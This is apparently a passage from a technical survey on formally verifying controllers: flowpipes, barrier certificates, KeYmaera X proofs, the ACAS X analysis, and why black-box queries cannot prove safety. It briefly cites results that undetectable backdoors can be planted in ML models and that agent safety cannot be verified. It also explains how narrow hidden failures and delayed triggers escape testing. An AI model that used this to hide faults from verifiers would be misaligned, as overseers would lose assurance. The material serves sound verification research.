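When the initial ranges were made ten times as wide, the range returned by JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models, also grew about tenfold. DynIbex's range grew about 200-fold, even though it split the largest initial set into 64 pieces. The true range must fit inside the narrowest of the four results, so nearly all of DynIbex's final width of 2.07 is over-approximation.

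### Reachability as a game

Flowpipes show what a given controller does, while *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is used to determine whether any controller could keep the system safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan trace this approach to Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry, who treated the problem as a game. One player chooses the commands, trying to avoid the unsafe states, and an opponent chooses the disturbance, trying to reach them.

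The method computes a value J(x, t) for every state and time. In the example, x + 0.5 is the distance to the unsafe states, and J is the smallest distance that occurs between time t and the horizon T if both players play as well as possible. The player who controls the system can keep it safe from exactly those states where J is positive. For the plant dx/dt = u + w, J satisfies the partial differential equation

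∂J/∂t + min{0, max_u min_w (∂J/∂x)(u + w)} = 0, with J(x, T) = x + 0.5.

The maximum represents the best command and the minimum over w the worst disturbance. The outer minimum with 0 makes an earlier close approach still count even if the system later moves away from danger.

If commands can range from −1 to 1 and the disturbance from −0.1 to 0.1, the controller can always outweigh the disturbance. The solution is J = x + 0.5, so the controller can guarantee safety from every state that is not already unsafe. If the disturbance can range from −2 to 2, it can push the state down by 1 per time unit whatever the controller does. The value at the start is then x + 0.5 − T, and no controller can guarantee safety from a state at or below T − 0.5.

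The approach works for nonlinear plants and also yields a control strategy. However, computers usually solve the equation on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 50 points per variable, a system with ten variables needs about 10^17 points, whereas a zonotope with 200 generators for the same system takes only 2,010 numbers to store.

The method looks for the best possible commands, so it uses the plant's equations and the limits on the commands but no controller code. It is therefore useful when the controller is hidden, but it shows only that safe commands exist, and a learned policy may choose different ones.

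### What random simulation can miss

Chen and Sankaranarayanan's automaton had only three continuous variables and one disturbance, yet one of its modes appeared in just 6 of 5,000 random runs. They also mention a more realistic system in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. If, for example, one run in a billion violates the specification, 100 million independent runs have about a 90% chance of finding no violation. A flowpipe contains every trajectory, however rare.

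*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) analyzes an insulin pump controller that chooses between five insulin rates every five minutes, depending on the glucose level its sensor reports. The analysis assumes that the patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrates and goes to sleep with a blood glucose level between 120 and 160 mg/dl. The sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl in either direction, with any pattern of errors over time. Over the following 12 hours, the glucose level must never fall below 70 mg/dl, which can cause seizures or a coma, or rise above 300, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition. During the last two hours, it must also stay below 180.

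The plant is a nonlinear model of how the body processes insulin and glucose, which the researchers simplified to at most nine variables. The controller acts 144 times in 12 hours, and each time the range of possible readings can allow several different insulin rates. To limit the number of flowpipes, the researchers modified the tool Flow*, which uses Taylor models, to merge flowpipes covering the same time interval. Each analysis then took less than half an hour.

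Chen and Sankaranarayanan show the results for two versions of the controller. The tool proved that glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for one version but returned "unknown" for the other. Set-based tools usually cannot produce a concrete counterexample when a proof fails in this way.

The proof also depends on how well the model describes the patient. Chen and colleagues used one published set of patient parameters. They replaced the equations for digesting a meal with simpler curves that closely matched simulations, but did not add the remaining error to the flowpipe. They argue that the original equations themselves only approximate laboratory measurements. That is a reasonable defence of the simpler curves, but the guarantee still covers only the simplified model with those parameters, not every patient.

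### What current tools can handle

For linear plants without mode switches, size is no longer the main obstacle. In the 2026 competition, CORA computed the highest temperature at the centre of a heated block, modelled as a grid with one variable per point. It took 22 seconds for 8,000 variables and about 20 minutes for 125,000. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach solved the version with a million. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a specialised method that has handled more than a billion variables. It exploits the fact that each variable depends on only a few others, and it computes only the parts of the reachable set needed to check the property.

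Developers often tune their tools for known benchmarks, so the organisers also generated new random linear systems and placed the unsafe states close to the reachable set. CORA solved all six without manual tuning, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved the three with up to 100 variables. Althoff and colleagues list as a main observation of the year that tools could now solve harder random problems.

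Uncertainty about when a system switches modes can add more computing time than thousands of extra variables. The linear version of the spacecraft benchmark has only four continuous variables. When the spacecraft aborted its approach at exactly 120 minutes, CORA took 11 seconds. When it could abort at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA took 239 seconds, and JuliaReach did not produce a proof.

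Nonlinear plants remain much harder, and Chen and Sankaranarayanan put the practical limit at tens of variables. The largest nonlinear benchmark in 2026 modeled a power grid recovering from a fault, with 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations. Only CORA solved it, in 299 seconds. JuliaReach solved a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables in 0.4 seconds. CORA took 571 seconds, after its developers split the initial set into 13 parts and placed two artificial guards by hand to keep the sets from growing.

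A tool's settings can matter as much as its algorithms. Geretti and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) gives JuliaReach's time for one chemical reaction as 3,810 seconds. A year later it took 217 seconds, after its developers looked for better settings and started changing them partway through the run. An engineer new to the tool may not find such settings.

Two tools that return "verified" for the same benchmark may have proved different things. In a traffic scenario, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach all showed that a car following a planned path avoids collisions, and JuliaReach was the fastest at 32 seconds. But JuliaReach does not support disturbances that change over time, so it treated them as unknown constants. Its proof does not cover a gust of wind that changes direction halfway through. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) confirmed in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*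 that the results of all three tools are reproducible.

### What the computation reads

To build a flowpipe, a tool needs the *vector field*, the function that gives the rate of change for every state, input and disturbance. The linear method uses the matrix A. Conservative linearization also needs derivatives of the equations and a bound on the error, and Taylor models need the equations in a form the tool can evaluate on polynomials. For a hybrid automaton, the tool also needs the guards, invariants and resets. Simulated runs cannot replace this information, although a known bound on how quickly nearby trajectories separate can turn a run into an enclosure.

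The vector field of a closed loop includes the controller. In the traffic scenario, for example, the researchers inserted the formula for the steering and acceleration commands into the car's equations before the analysis. If the controller is hidden, the tool can still treat its command as another disturbance. Suppose that in the continuous running example u is known only to lie between −2 and 2. The state can then fall by up to 2.1 per time unit, and the flowpipe reaches the unsafe states after about 0.71 time units. Until then the system is safe with any controller that keeps u within these limits, but the tool cannot prove that it is safe afterward.

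As with the cells, a tight enough bound on the commands can replace the controller's formula. If the command always lies within 0.3 of −x, the unknown part of the command and the disturbance together contribute at most 0.4 in either direction. The state then never falls below −0.4, and the system is safe for all time. With a bound of 0.5, the flowpipe reaches the unsafe states after about 2.8 time units.

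## Safety certificates and deductive proofs

Model checking and reachability analysis can both prove safety for all time by reaching a fixed point, a set that no trajectory can leave. A verifier can also start with such a set, called an *invariant set*, and skip the search. The set must contain every initial state and no unsafe state. Finding a suitable set can be hard, but checking it only requires looking one step ahead from each of its states, so errors do not build up over time.

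### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant set by a function B of the state, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. In discrete time, let f(x, u, w) be the next state after state x, command u and disturbance w, and let u = π(x) be the controller. B must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
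3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance w.

In the discrete running example, B(x) = −x is a barrier certificate. B lies between −2 and −1 on the initial states, from 1 to 2, and is at least 0.5 on the unsafe states, x ≤ −0.5. The third condition concerns all x ≥ 0 and holds because the closed loop turns x into 0.5x, which is also nonnegative.

Now suppose the verifier knows only that the command lies between −2 and 2. At x = 0 the controller might command −2, which takes the state to −1, so the third condition fails. No other certificate would work, because two such commands in a row take the state from 1 to 0 and then to −1, which is unsafe. Only the third condition depends on the controller, and it does so at every state in the set. For B(x) = −x, it requires u ≥ −2x for every x ≥ 0.

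Continuous time has no next state, so the third condition instead requires the rate of change dB/dt to be negative wherever B(x) = 0, for every allowed disturbance. A trajectory that reaches the boundary therefore turns back at once. In the continuous example, dx/dt = −x + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1, B(x) = −x fails because the disturbance can push the state below 0. B(x) = −x − 0.2 works because at its boundary, x = −0.2, the state rises at a rate of at least 0.1.

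A *Lyapunov function* is a similar certificate for stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen state. In discrete time, the function V must be zero at the chosen state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). For the running example, V(x) = x² meets these conditions, since each step divides V by four. But it does not prove safety, because the smallest set of the form V(x) ≤ c that contains the initial state 2 is the interval from −2 to 2, which includes unsafe states.

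### How to find a certificate

When the plant, controller and certificate are all polynomials, an engineer can use *sum-of-squares programming*. A sum of squares is never negative, so writing a polynomial as one proves that it is never negative. For the first condition in the example, x must not be negative between 1 and 2, and the following identity proves it:

x = 1 + (x − 1)² + (x − 1)(2 − x).

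The last product is non-negative exactly when x is between 1 and 2, and the other terms are never negative. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. A solver finds such identities by representing each sum of squares by a matrix and searching over the allowed matrices with convex optimisation. For polynomials of degree 6, the matrix grows from 84 rows with six variables to 1,771 with twenty.

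The third condition causes an extra difficulty, because it applies only where the unknown B is non-positive, and this makes the search non-convex. A common remedy is to demand that B never increases at any step, inside or outside the set. This stricter condition rejects B(x) = −x, which rises from −2 to −1 when the state halves from 2 to 1. A single ReLU neuron provides a certificate that does satisfy it:

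B(x) = ReLU(−x) − 0.25.

This function equals −0.25 for all x ≥ 0, is at least 0.25 on the unsafe states, and gets smaller when a negative state halves. But neither this function nor a ReLU controller is a polynomial. Li and colleagues name the restriction to particular kinds of function as a weakness of sum-of-squares methods, along with poor scaling.

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* can produce neural certificates. A learner fits a candidate to a finite set of states, and a verifier searches for any state where the candidate violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to its data and refits the candidate.

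If candidates have the form B(x) = c − x and the learner starts with the states 1, 2 and −0.5, the first two conditions allow any c above −0.5 and up to 1. The learner picks the midpoint, 0.25. The verifier finds that x = 0.3 moves to 0.15, where B is positive. The learner adds 0.15 to the states where B must be non-positive, which limits c to at most 0.15. The new midpoint is −0.175, which passes because halving any state above −0.175 leaves it above −0.175. In general, the loop isn't guaranteed to end. For example, a learner that always picked the largest allowed c would keep halving it and never reach a valid certificate.

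In this loop, the learner can work from recorded runs without access to the controller's internals, since a bad guess does no harm. The verifier needs more access because it must rule out a violation at every state, including untested ones. It uses the plant's equations and the controller's formula, or guaranteed bounds on them. Methods that obtain certificates from samples alone must add assumptions about behavior between the samples.

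### Checking a neural certificate

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists certificate functions among the main formal methods for learned policies. A neural certificate B has to be checked together with the policy network π and the plant f. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, joins all three into a *computation graph* of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Given a state x, the graph computes, for example, B(x) − B(f(x, π(x))). If this difference is never negative, B never increases.

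The tool then works through the following steps:

1. Choose a box of states.
2. Replace each nonlinear operation with linear lower and upper bounds that hold throughout the box, and combine them into one linear lower bound for the whole graph.
3. Find the minimum of that linear function over the box, which takes only simple arithmetic.
4. If the minimum meets the requirement, the box is done. Otherwise, split the box and repeat.

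For the one-neuron certificate and the two-neuron controller, a box from −2 to 2 gives loose bounds because the ReLUs bend at zero. Splitting the box at zero makes every ReLU linear on each half. The difference is then exactly 0 on the right half and −0.5x on the left half, so two boxes are enough to complete the check.

Larger networks need many more boxes, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at a time. Li and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose solvers, which make little use of such hardware.

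A Lyapunov function V cannot decrease at the chosen state, because it is zero there before and after the step. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, so they do not prove that V decreases very close to that state.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

A certificate can also be one step in a longer proof that a computer checks line by line. *Differential dynamic logic* is a language for such proofs. It describes a hybrid system as a program:

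| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to any real number |
| ?P | Continues only if P is true |
| a; b | Runs a, then b |
| a ∪ b | Runs either a or b |
| a* | Repeats a any number of times |
| x′ = e & P | Follows the differential equation for any length of time while P holds |

The formula [a]P means that P holds after every possible run of program a. The safety of the discrete running example becomes

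1 ≤ x ≤ 2 → [(u := −x; x := x + 0.5u)*] x > −0.5.

Proving a property of a loop means choosing a *loop invariant* and showing that it holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the requirement. With the invariant x ≥ 0, these are the same as the three barrier conditions. For the second condition, a rule substitutes the assigned values into the invariant, which leaves the statement that 0.5x ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ 0.

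The logic can also describe a controller whose code nobody has read. Replacing u := −x with u := *; ?(u ≥ −2x) allows any command that passes the test, and the same invariant still works. The proof then covers every controller whose commands always pass. Showing that a particular controller's commands always pass still requires some access to that controller.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements this logic. A small core program checks each proof step, and external solvers handle the arithmetic, so a user must trust both. Proofs can contain symbols instead of numbers. In the 2025 competition described by Geretti and colleagues, one benchmark required narrow bounds on the sum of three chemical concentrations under three settings of the reaction rates. The reachability tools took between 69 and 6,287 seconds per setting. KeYmaera X proved in half a second that the sum stays constant for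 all reaction rates and all time, because the terms of its derivative cancel. Unlike the reachability tools' flowpipes, this proof does not bound the individual concentrations.

Most proofs need more ingenuity. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that automatic methods for constructing invariants work only for limited kinds of system, and that when a proof fails, the user has to work out whether the failure reflects a real counterexample.

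### The ACAS X proof

Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, shows how such a proof can apply to a controller too large to analyse directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to advise pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close. Its advice comes mainly from a table of scores optimised in advance by computer. The table has more than 29 million regions between its grid points, too many to verify directly according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

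They instead asked when a piece of advice is safe, whichever system gives it. Their model in differential dynamic logic has roughly this form:

(start ∧ L) → [((keep advice ∪ (choose advice; ?L)); choose acceleration; fly)*] no collision.

"No collision" means that the intruder stays outside the 500-by-100-foot zone introduced earlier. L is a formula for the *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which the chosen advice prevents a collision. The table does not appear in the model.

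L is based on the least that a pilot may do to follow the advice. For "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and then holds that speed. From level flight, this takes about 3.1 seconds and 39 feet of climb, and the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. An intruder at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet a second, is therefore in the safe region only if it is more than about 4,940 feet ahead. Climbing harder only increases the separation.

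KeYmaera X verified that no collision happens as long as all advice satisfies L. Later versions of the model added slow reactions and subsequent changes of advice. All of them assume perfect sensors, an intruder that keeps its speed and direction, and no turns by either aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly relaxed these assumptions by letting the intruder make its own decisions, including unhelpful ones.

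Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, then compared the table with the safe regions at all of the table's roughly 648 billion grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was outside its safe region and some other advice was provably safe. With a pilot delay of three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% included points where no advice was provably safe, so not all of them were safe.

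In one counterexample, the intruder is 1,200 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. Without any advice, they would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when their paths cross. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who follows it levels off and passes within 67 feet of the intruder's altitude. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve them. The ACAS X team had also found this behaviour by simulating a very similar encounter.

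Many counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. The 2016 analysis allowed for these corrections and found between 32 million and 899 million points where no later correction was guaranteed to avoid a collision, but different initial advice would have been. The count depended on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

Even so, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates between grid points in flight, and a check at 648 billion points gives no guarantee for the states in between. The theorem about L is proved, but its link to the real controller relies on those sampled points. One remedy is to check L during flight and override unsafe advice, as a safety filter does. Another is to prove a bound on the controller for whole regions of states. Researchers have since tried this for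 neural networks that give similar vertical advice.

### Who writes the proof

The ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). Part of the work came from using two formulas for the safe region. One quantifies over all future times, which makes safety easier to prove, while the other does not, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. The researchers proved the formulas equivalent under the model's starting conditions, but transferring the safety proof from one to the other took more than 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, reduced this to 16 with a method that proves only the changed part and carries the rest over automatically.

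KeYmaera X's built-in automation has also improved. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automation proved 85 of 141 nonlinear problems without help, up from 59 a year earlier. It proved five of eight larger case studies from rail, aviation and robotics, while proof scripts written for each problem succeeded on all eight.

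Language models can now write such scripts. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a script, the prover runs it, and GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before trying again. This procedure proved all five case studies, none of which the built-in automation could prove. When GPT-5 received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. Eight runs on a problem cost about $6 to $16. A human expert had needed three days to prove one of the five, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant.

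Another case study concerns a forest department that must keep the numbers of predators and prey above set minimums. It can add animals only at unpredictable times, which may be arbitrarily far apart. GPT-5's 49-line proof uses the one pair of population sizes at which births and deaths balance. The department raises both populations to those sizes, and they stay there until it can add animals again. The proof assumes that neither population starts above that level. GPT-5 supplied the loop invariant, the number of animals to add and a rarely used rule for the differential equations, and KeYmaera X checked every step. A wrong suggestion from a language model wastes time, but the prover does not accept it as a proof.

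This greatly reduces the labour of proof, but the proof still requires a model of the system. GPT-5 started from a formula that already contained the equations of motion, the controller's options and the requirement. In a second experiment, it also had to work out a control strategy and the starting conditions under which that strategy succeeds. It solved four of the five problems, again with the equations given. If a supplier withholds a controller's code, a language model has no formula to reason about either.

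*Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) studies the step before the proof, which is writing the formal model of motion. A theorem prover offers less protection at this step, because a proof can be valid even if the formal model gives a car the wrong braking force.

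## Why a finite number of queries cannot prove a controller safe

Every proof so far that a particular closed loop is safe has used either the controller's formula or guaranteed bounds on its commands. A verifier with only black-box access has neither. It has only the commands the controller returns for the inputs it queries. How much this matters depends on what people mean by an opaque controller.

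### Three meanings of "opaque"

A learned policy can be opaque in three different ways:

- *Withheld*: the verifier does not have the weights or code, for example because the supplier treats them as a trade secret.
- *Unintelligible*: the weights are available, but no person can work out from them why the policy issues a particular command.
- *Intractable*: the weights are available, but analysing them would take too much time or memory.

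A verifier lacks access only when a network's weights are withheld. Weights that people cannot interpret are still usable, because a verification tool bounds the network's output by doing arithmetic with them. CORA proved the cruise-control network safe although nobody had explained what its 100 neurons do.

Verification can be intractable, meaning that it takes too much computation to be practical. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying neural networks that calculate with coarsely rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard. The task is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, and no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for AI agents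 with limited memory and running time, even when the verifier has the agent's full description.

Like the undecidability theorems, these results concern the worst case and do not rule out proofs about particular networks. The 2020 report also presents a method that runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on its benchmarks.

### The indistinguishability argument

The case against proving safety by queries alone has three steps:

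1. Safety is a claim about every allowed initial state and every allowed disturbance.
2. A finite number of queries reveals the controller's output for only finitely many inputs.
3. Whatever answers a safe controller gives, some other admissible controller gives exactly the same answers and is unsafe.

When a safe controller and an unsafe one give the same answers to every query a verifier makes, the verifier must return the same verdict on both. If it returns "verified" for the safe one, it is therefore unsound. A sound verifier can return "falsified" when a query exposes a violation, but otherwise it must return "unknown".

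In the running example, suppose the hidden controller matches the safe one, u = −x, except on an interval of width 0.001 somewhere between 1 and 2, where it commands −6. This command lowers the state by 3, so from anywhere between 1 and 2 it leads to a state between −2 and −1, which is unsafe. Adding four ReLU neurons to the network's original two is enough to create this dip, though with very steep sides instead of vertical ones.

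Suppose a verifier queries the controller at 1,000 points chosen uniformly at random between 1 and 2. Each query misses the dip with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formulas. If a random query hits the failure region with probability ε, then m independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and finding it with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε queries. The verifier needs about 4,600 queries for a 99% chance of finding this dip. If the dip were a thousand times narrower, the same 4,600 queries would all miss it with probability above 99%.

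Evenly spaced queries do better than random ones if the verifier knows how narrow a dip can be. Queries 0.001 apart will always find any dip at least that wide. If the verifier does not know the minimum width, it cannot rule out a narrower dip, because any k queries leave a gap of at least 1/(k + 1) somewhere between 1 and 2, and a dip narrower than the gap fits inside it.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help either. A query outside the dip returns −x regardless of where the dip is, so it gives no hint about where to look next. Srivastava proves a general version of this. If the failure region is placed at random so that each input has probability ε of lying in it, then m queries find it with probability at most mε, however the verifier chooses them.

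Many testing tools search for failures using a score, such as *robustness*, which Corso and colleagues describe as a measure of how far a run stays from violating the specification. A search can follow falling scores towards a failure, but in this example no falling scores lead to the failure. Every run that misses the dip stays more than 0.5 away from the unsafe states, including a run that starts right beside it.

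A failure can also occur after a test has ended. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that counts down from some number and then performs a forbidden operation. However long a tester watches, a program with a longer countdown will pass. A controller with an internal timer could fail in the same way after months of normal operation.

### Narrow failures in trained networks

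The argument depends on which controllers count as admissible. Narrow failures also occur in networks that nobody has tampered with, even though a dip of width 0.001 looks contrived and one might expect training to produce smoother behaviour.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the unmanned-aircraft variant of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. This variant advises turns instead of climbs and descents, and its 45 neural networks approximate a table too large to carry on board. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were losing their vertical separation. The batches averaged 0.07 near mid-air collisions each, so more than 90 batches contained none.

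Collisions could nevertheless happen under a much wider range of conditions than they did in the simulations. In the failures found by 150 million simulation runs, the aircraft using the system flew at no more than 343 feet per second, but a systematic search found a failure at 964 feet per second. In another failure, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps from one number to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

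A failure that is rare in tests may be common in use. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and then someone buys the car in a region where it snows on nearly every trip. The (1 − ε)^m formula describes the chance of finding a failure under the test conditions, so it does not bound how often that failure will occur elsewhere.

The problem is worse if the supplier is untrustworthy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method of querying can distinguish some altered models from the originals.

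### Trying every input

The third step of the argument fails if the verifier can query every input, which is possible in principle because a digital controller receives numbers with finitely many digits. But four 32-bit inputs have 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible combinations. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

An engineer can reduce this number by rounding the inputs before they reach the controller. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this method to networks like those in the collision-avoidance system. The networks have five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Rounding left 32 possible distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, which makes 860,672 combinations.

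Running a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on all of these took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. The results are enough to check any requirement about which advice the network gives for which inputs. ReluVal, a tool that analyses the weights, took 171 seconds to check a single requirement for the same network without rounding. Enumeration can also use the same software that will run in the aircraft, so its results include the effects of the computer's rounding errors, which many weight-based tools do not model exactly.

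This proof is exact and does not require access to the network's weights. It relies instead on knowing that all inputs that round to the same values produce the same advice. The system must therefore also round its inputs in flight. If engineers rounded them only during the tests, the proof would not cover the original network.

Knowing the advice for every input is not yet a proof that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move. Bak and Tran extended the method to the closed loop by working backwards from a collision:

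1. Divide the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, into small sets.
2. For each set and each possible turn command, use the plant's equations to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in this earlier set, and keep only the states in which it really gives that command.
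4. Repeat from the states that remain. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, the rounded system is unsafe. If every chain dies out before then, it is safe.

For the full range of speeds, the method found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when the researchers replayed them on the original network without rounding. When they restricted the aircraft with the system to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method proved the rounded system safe, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once a second. The method also needs the plant's equations, so only the network can remain a black box.

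The method works because the networks have few inputs. A black-and-white image of just 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400, or about 10^120, possible values, so enumerating every input is infeasible for a controller that steers by camera.

### Controllers with memory

Enumeration also requires that the same input always produce the same command. Many controllers have memory. A cruise control, for example, behaves differently after the driver has touched the brake. A verifier then has to consider sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

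Franco and Gershenson calculate how many queries it can take to verify a policy. In their model, a policy sees only its last L observations, each with b possible values. They construct a safe policy that passes through every possible memory content before repeating one. For three observations with values 0 or 1, it can follow the cycle 00010111, which contains each of the eight three-digit combinations exactly once. If a verifier skips any one of them, the policy could do something dangerous there without being detected.

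Together with the shorter memories at the start, this makes b^L + L − 1 queries, or ten in the small example. For a controller that remembers ten readings with 100 possible values each, the number is about 10^20. The verifier needs this many queries even though the model lets it set the policy's memory to any content. With a real device, it usually has to reach each memory state through a sequence of inputs.

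*Black-box checking* is a method for this harder setting. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, assume that the hidden system is a deterministic automaton with at most n states, that the tester knows which inputs exist, and that a reset always returns the system to its initial state. The method combines learning with model checking:

1. Send sequences of inputs to the system, with a reset before each, and record the responses. Build an automaton that treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the system has responded alike to everything tried after them.
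2. Model-check this automaton against the requirement.
3. If the automaton violates the requirement, run the violating sequence on the real system. If the violation occurs there too, return "falsified". Otherwise, use the sequence to correct the automaton and go back to step 2.
4. If the automaton satisfies the requirement, run enough further sequences on the real system to expose any difference that is possible with at most n states. If a difference appears, correct the automaton and go back to step 2. If none appears, return "verified".

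*Grey-Box Checking*, by Elkind, Genest and colleagues, gives an example with a data-acquisition device whose interface has a known automaton but whose sensor and command unit are hidden. The property to check is that after the interface pauses, it resumes before it next sends data. The tool first assumes that the hidden parts can do anything, and the model checker finds a violation that begins with the sensor reporting an error. This is impossible on the real sensor, which does nothing until it receives a request. The tool corrects its automaton of the hidden parts, and the model checker finds no more violations. Further tests then show that the sensor can report an error after a request, so the automaton was still wrong and the search continues. Without these tests, the tool would have accepted a proof based on an incorrect model of the sensor.

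### The combination lock

The tests in step 4 can require an extremely large number of queries. For example, a lock might have a ten-digit keypad and a six-digit code. Each correct digit moves the lock to its next state, and any wrong digit sends it back to the start. The lock has seven states, and only the last one is unsafe. Until someone enters the whole code, the lock responds exactly like a harmless device that has no code.

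A test sequence of fewer than a million digits contains fewer than a million stretches of six consecutive digits, so it omits at least one of the million possible six-digit codes. The tests therefore can't rule out that the hidden device is a lock with that code. Peled and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with p possible inputs and up to n states, any method needs a number of inputs at least proportional to p^(n−1). This applies the indistinguishability argument to a system with a known bound on its number of states. For such a system, a proof is possible in principle but can take exponentially many queries.

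The number of tests needed depends heavily on how tight the bound is. Yannakakis explains in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that each additional state the hidden system might have multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs. If a tester has learned an automaton with 200 inputs and wants to allow for three more states, the number of tests increases by a factor of 200³, or eight million.

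Without any bound, the tester can keep going for as long as time permits. If the tester finds no error, either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest violation are larger than a certain size, which depends on how long the tests ran. This result is informative, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

Peled and colleagues call the combination locks pathological. They show that, for almost all randomly generated automata, the method finds an existing error after a number of inputs that grows polynomially with the number of states. To prove that there is no error, the number of tests needed still grows exponentially with the number of extra states the bound allows.

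### Black-box checking in practice

The largest evaluation of the method suggests that real errors are much easier to find than the worst case implies. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 77 automata that other researchers had learned from real network protocols and embedded controllers. It found 304 of 310 known violations over 50 repetitions, and an average of 278 in a single repetition.

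Thirty of the automata came from controller software by ASML, a manufacturer of chip-making machines, and the method found 96% of the violations in them. The largest of them had 3,966 states, but learned automata with an average of 14 states were enough to expose five violations. When a tool could learn the complete automaton, checking every intermediate version found violations with an average of 3% of the queries needed to learn the whole automaton. Pellen and colleagues also compared the method with a testing tool that selects inputs partly at random and does not learn a model. Black-box checking found all 48 violations selected for the comparison, while the testing tool found 32, although it could run ten times as many tests.

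These results concern falsification. When Pellen and colleagues' version of black-box checking finds no violation, it reports only that it has no evidence of one. They write that a tester can never be sure a learned automaton is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a bound on the number of states.

In the experiments, the program that searches for differences between the learned automaton and the true one never stops by itself. The researchers stopped it once the two were equivalent, which they could determine because they already had the true automaton. A tester with a real black box does not have it, and has to decide at some arbitrary point that enough tests have passed.

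Black-box checking tests a physical controller with a short list of abstract inputs, and a program called an *adapter* translates each one into a concrete signal. If the adapter always represents "car ahead is close" by a distance of 20 metres, the engineer cannot infer from the tests how the controller behaves at 19.9 metres without knowing that it treats the two distances alike.

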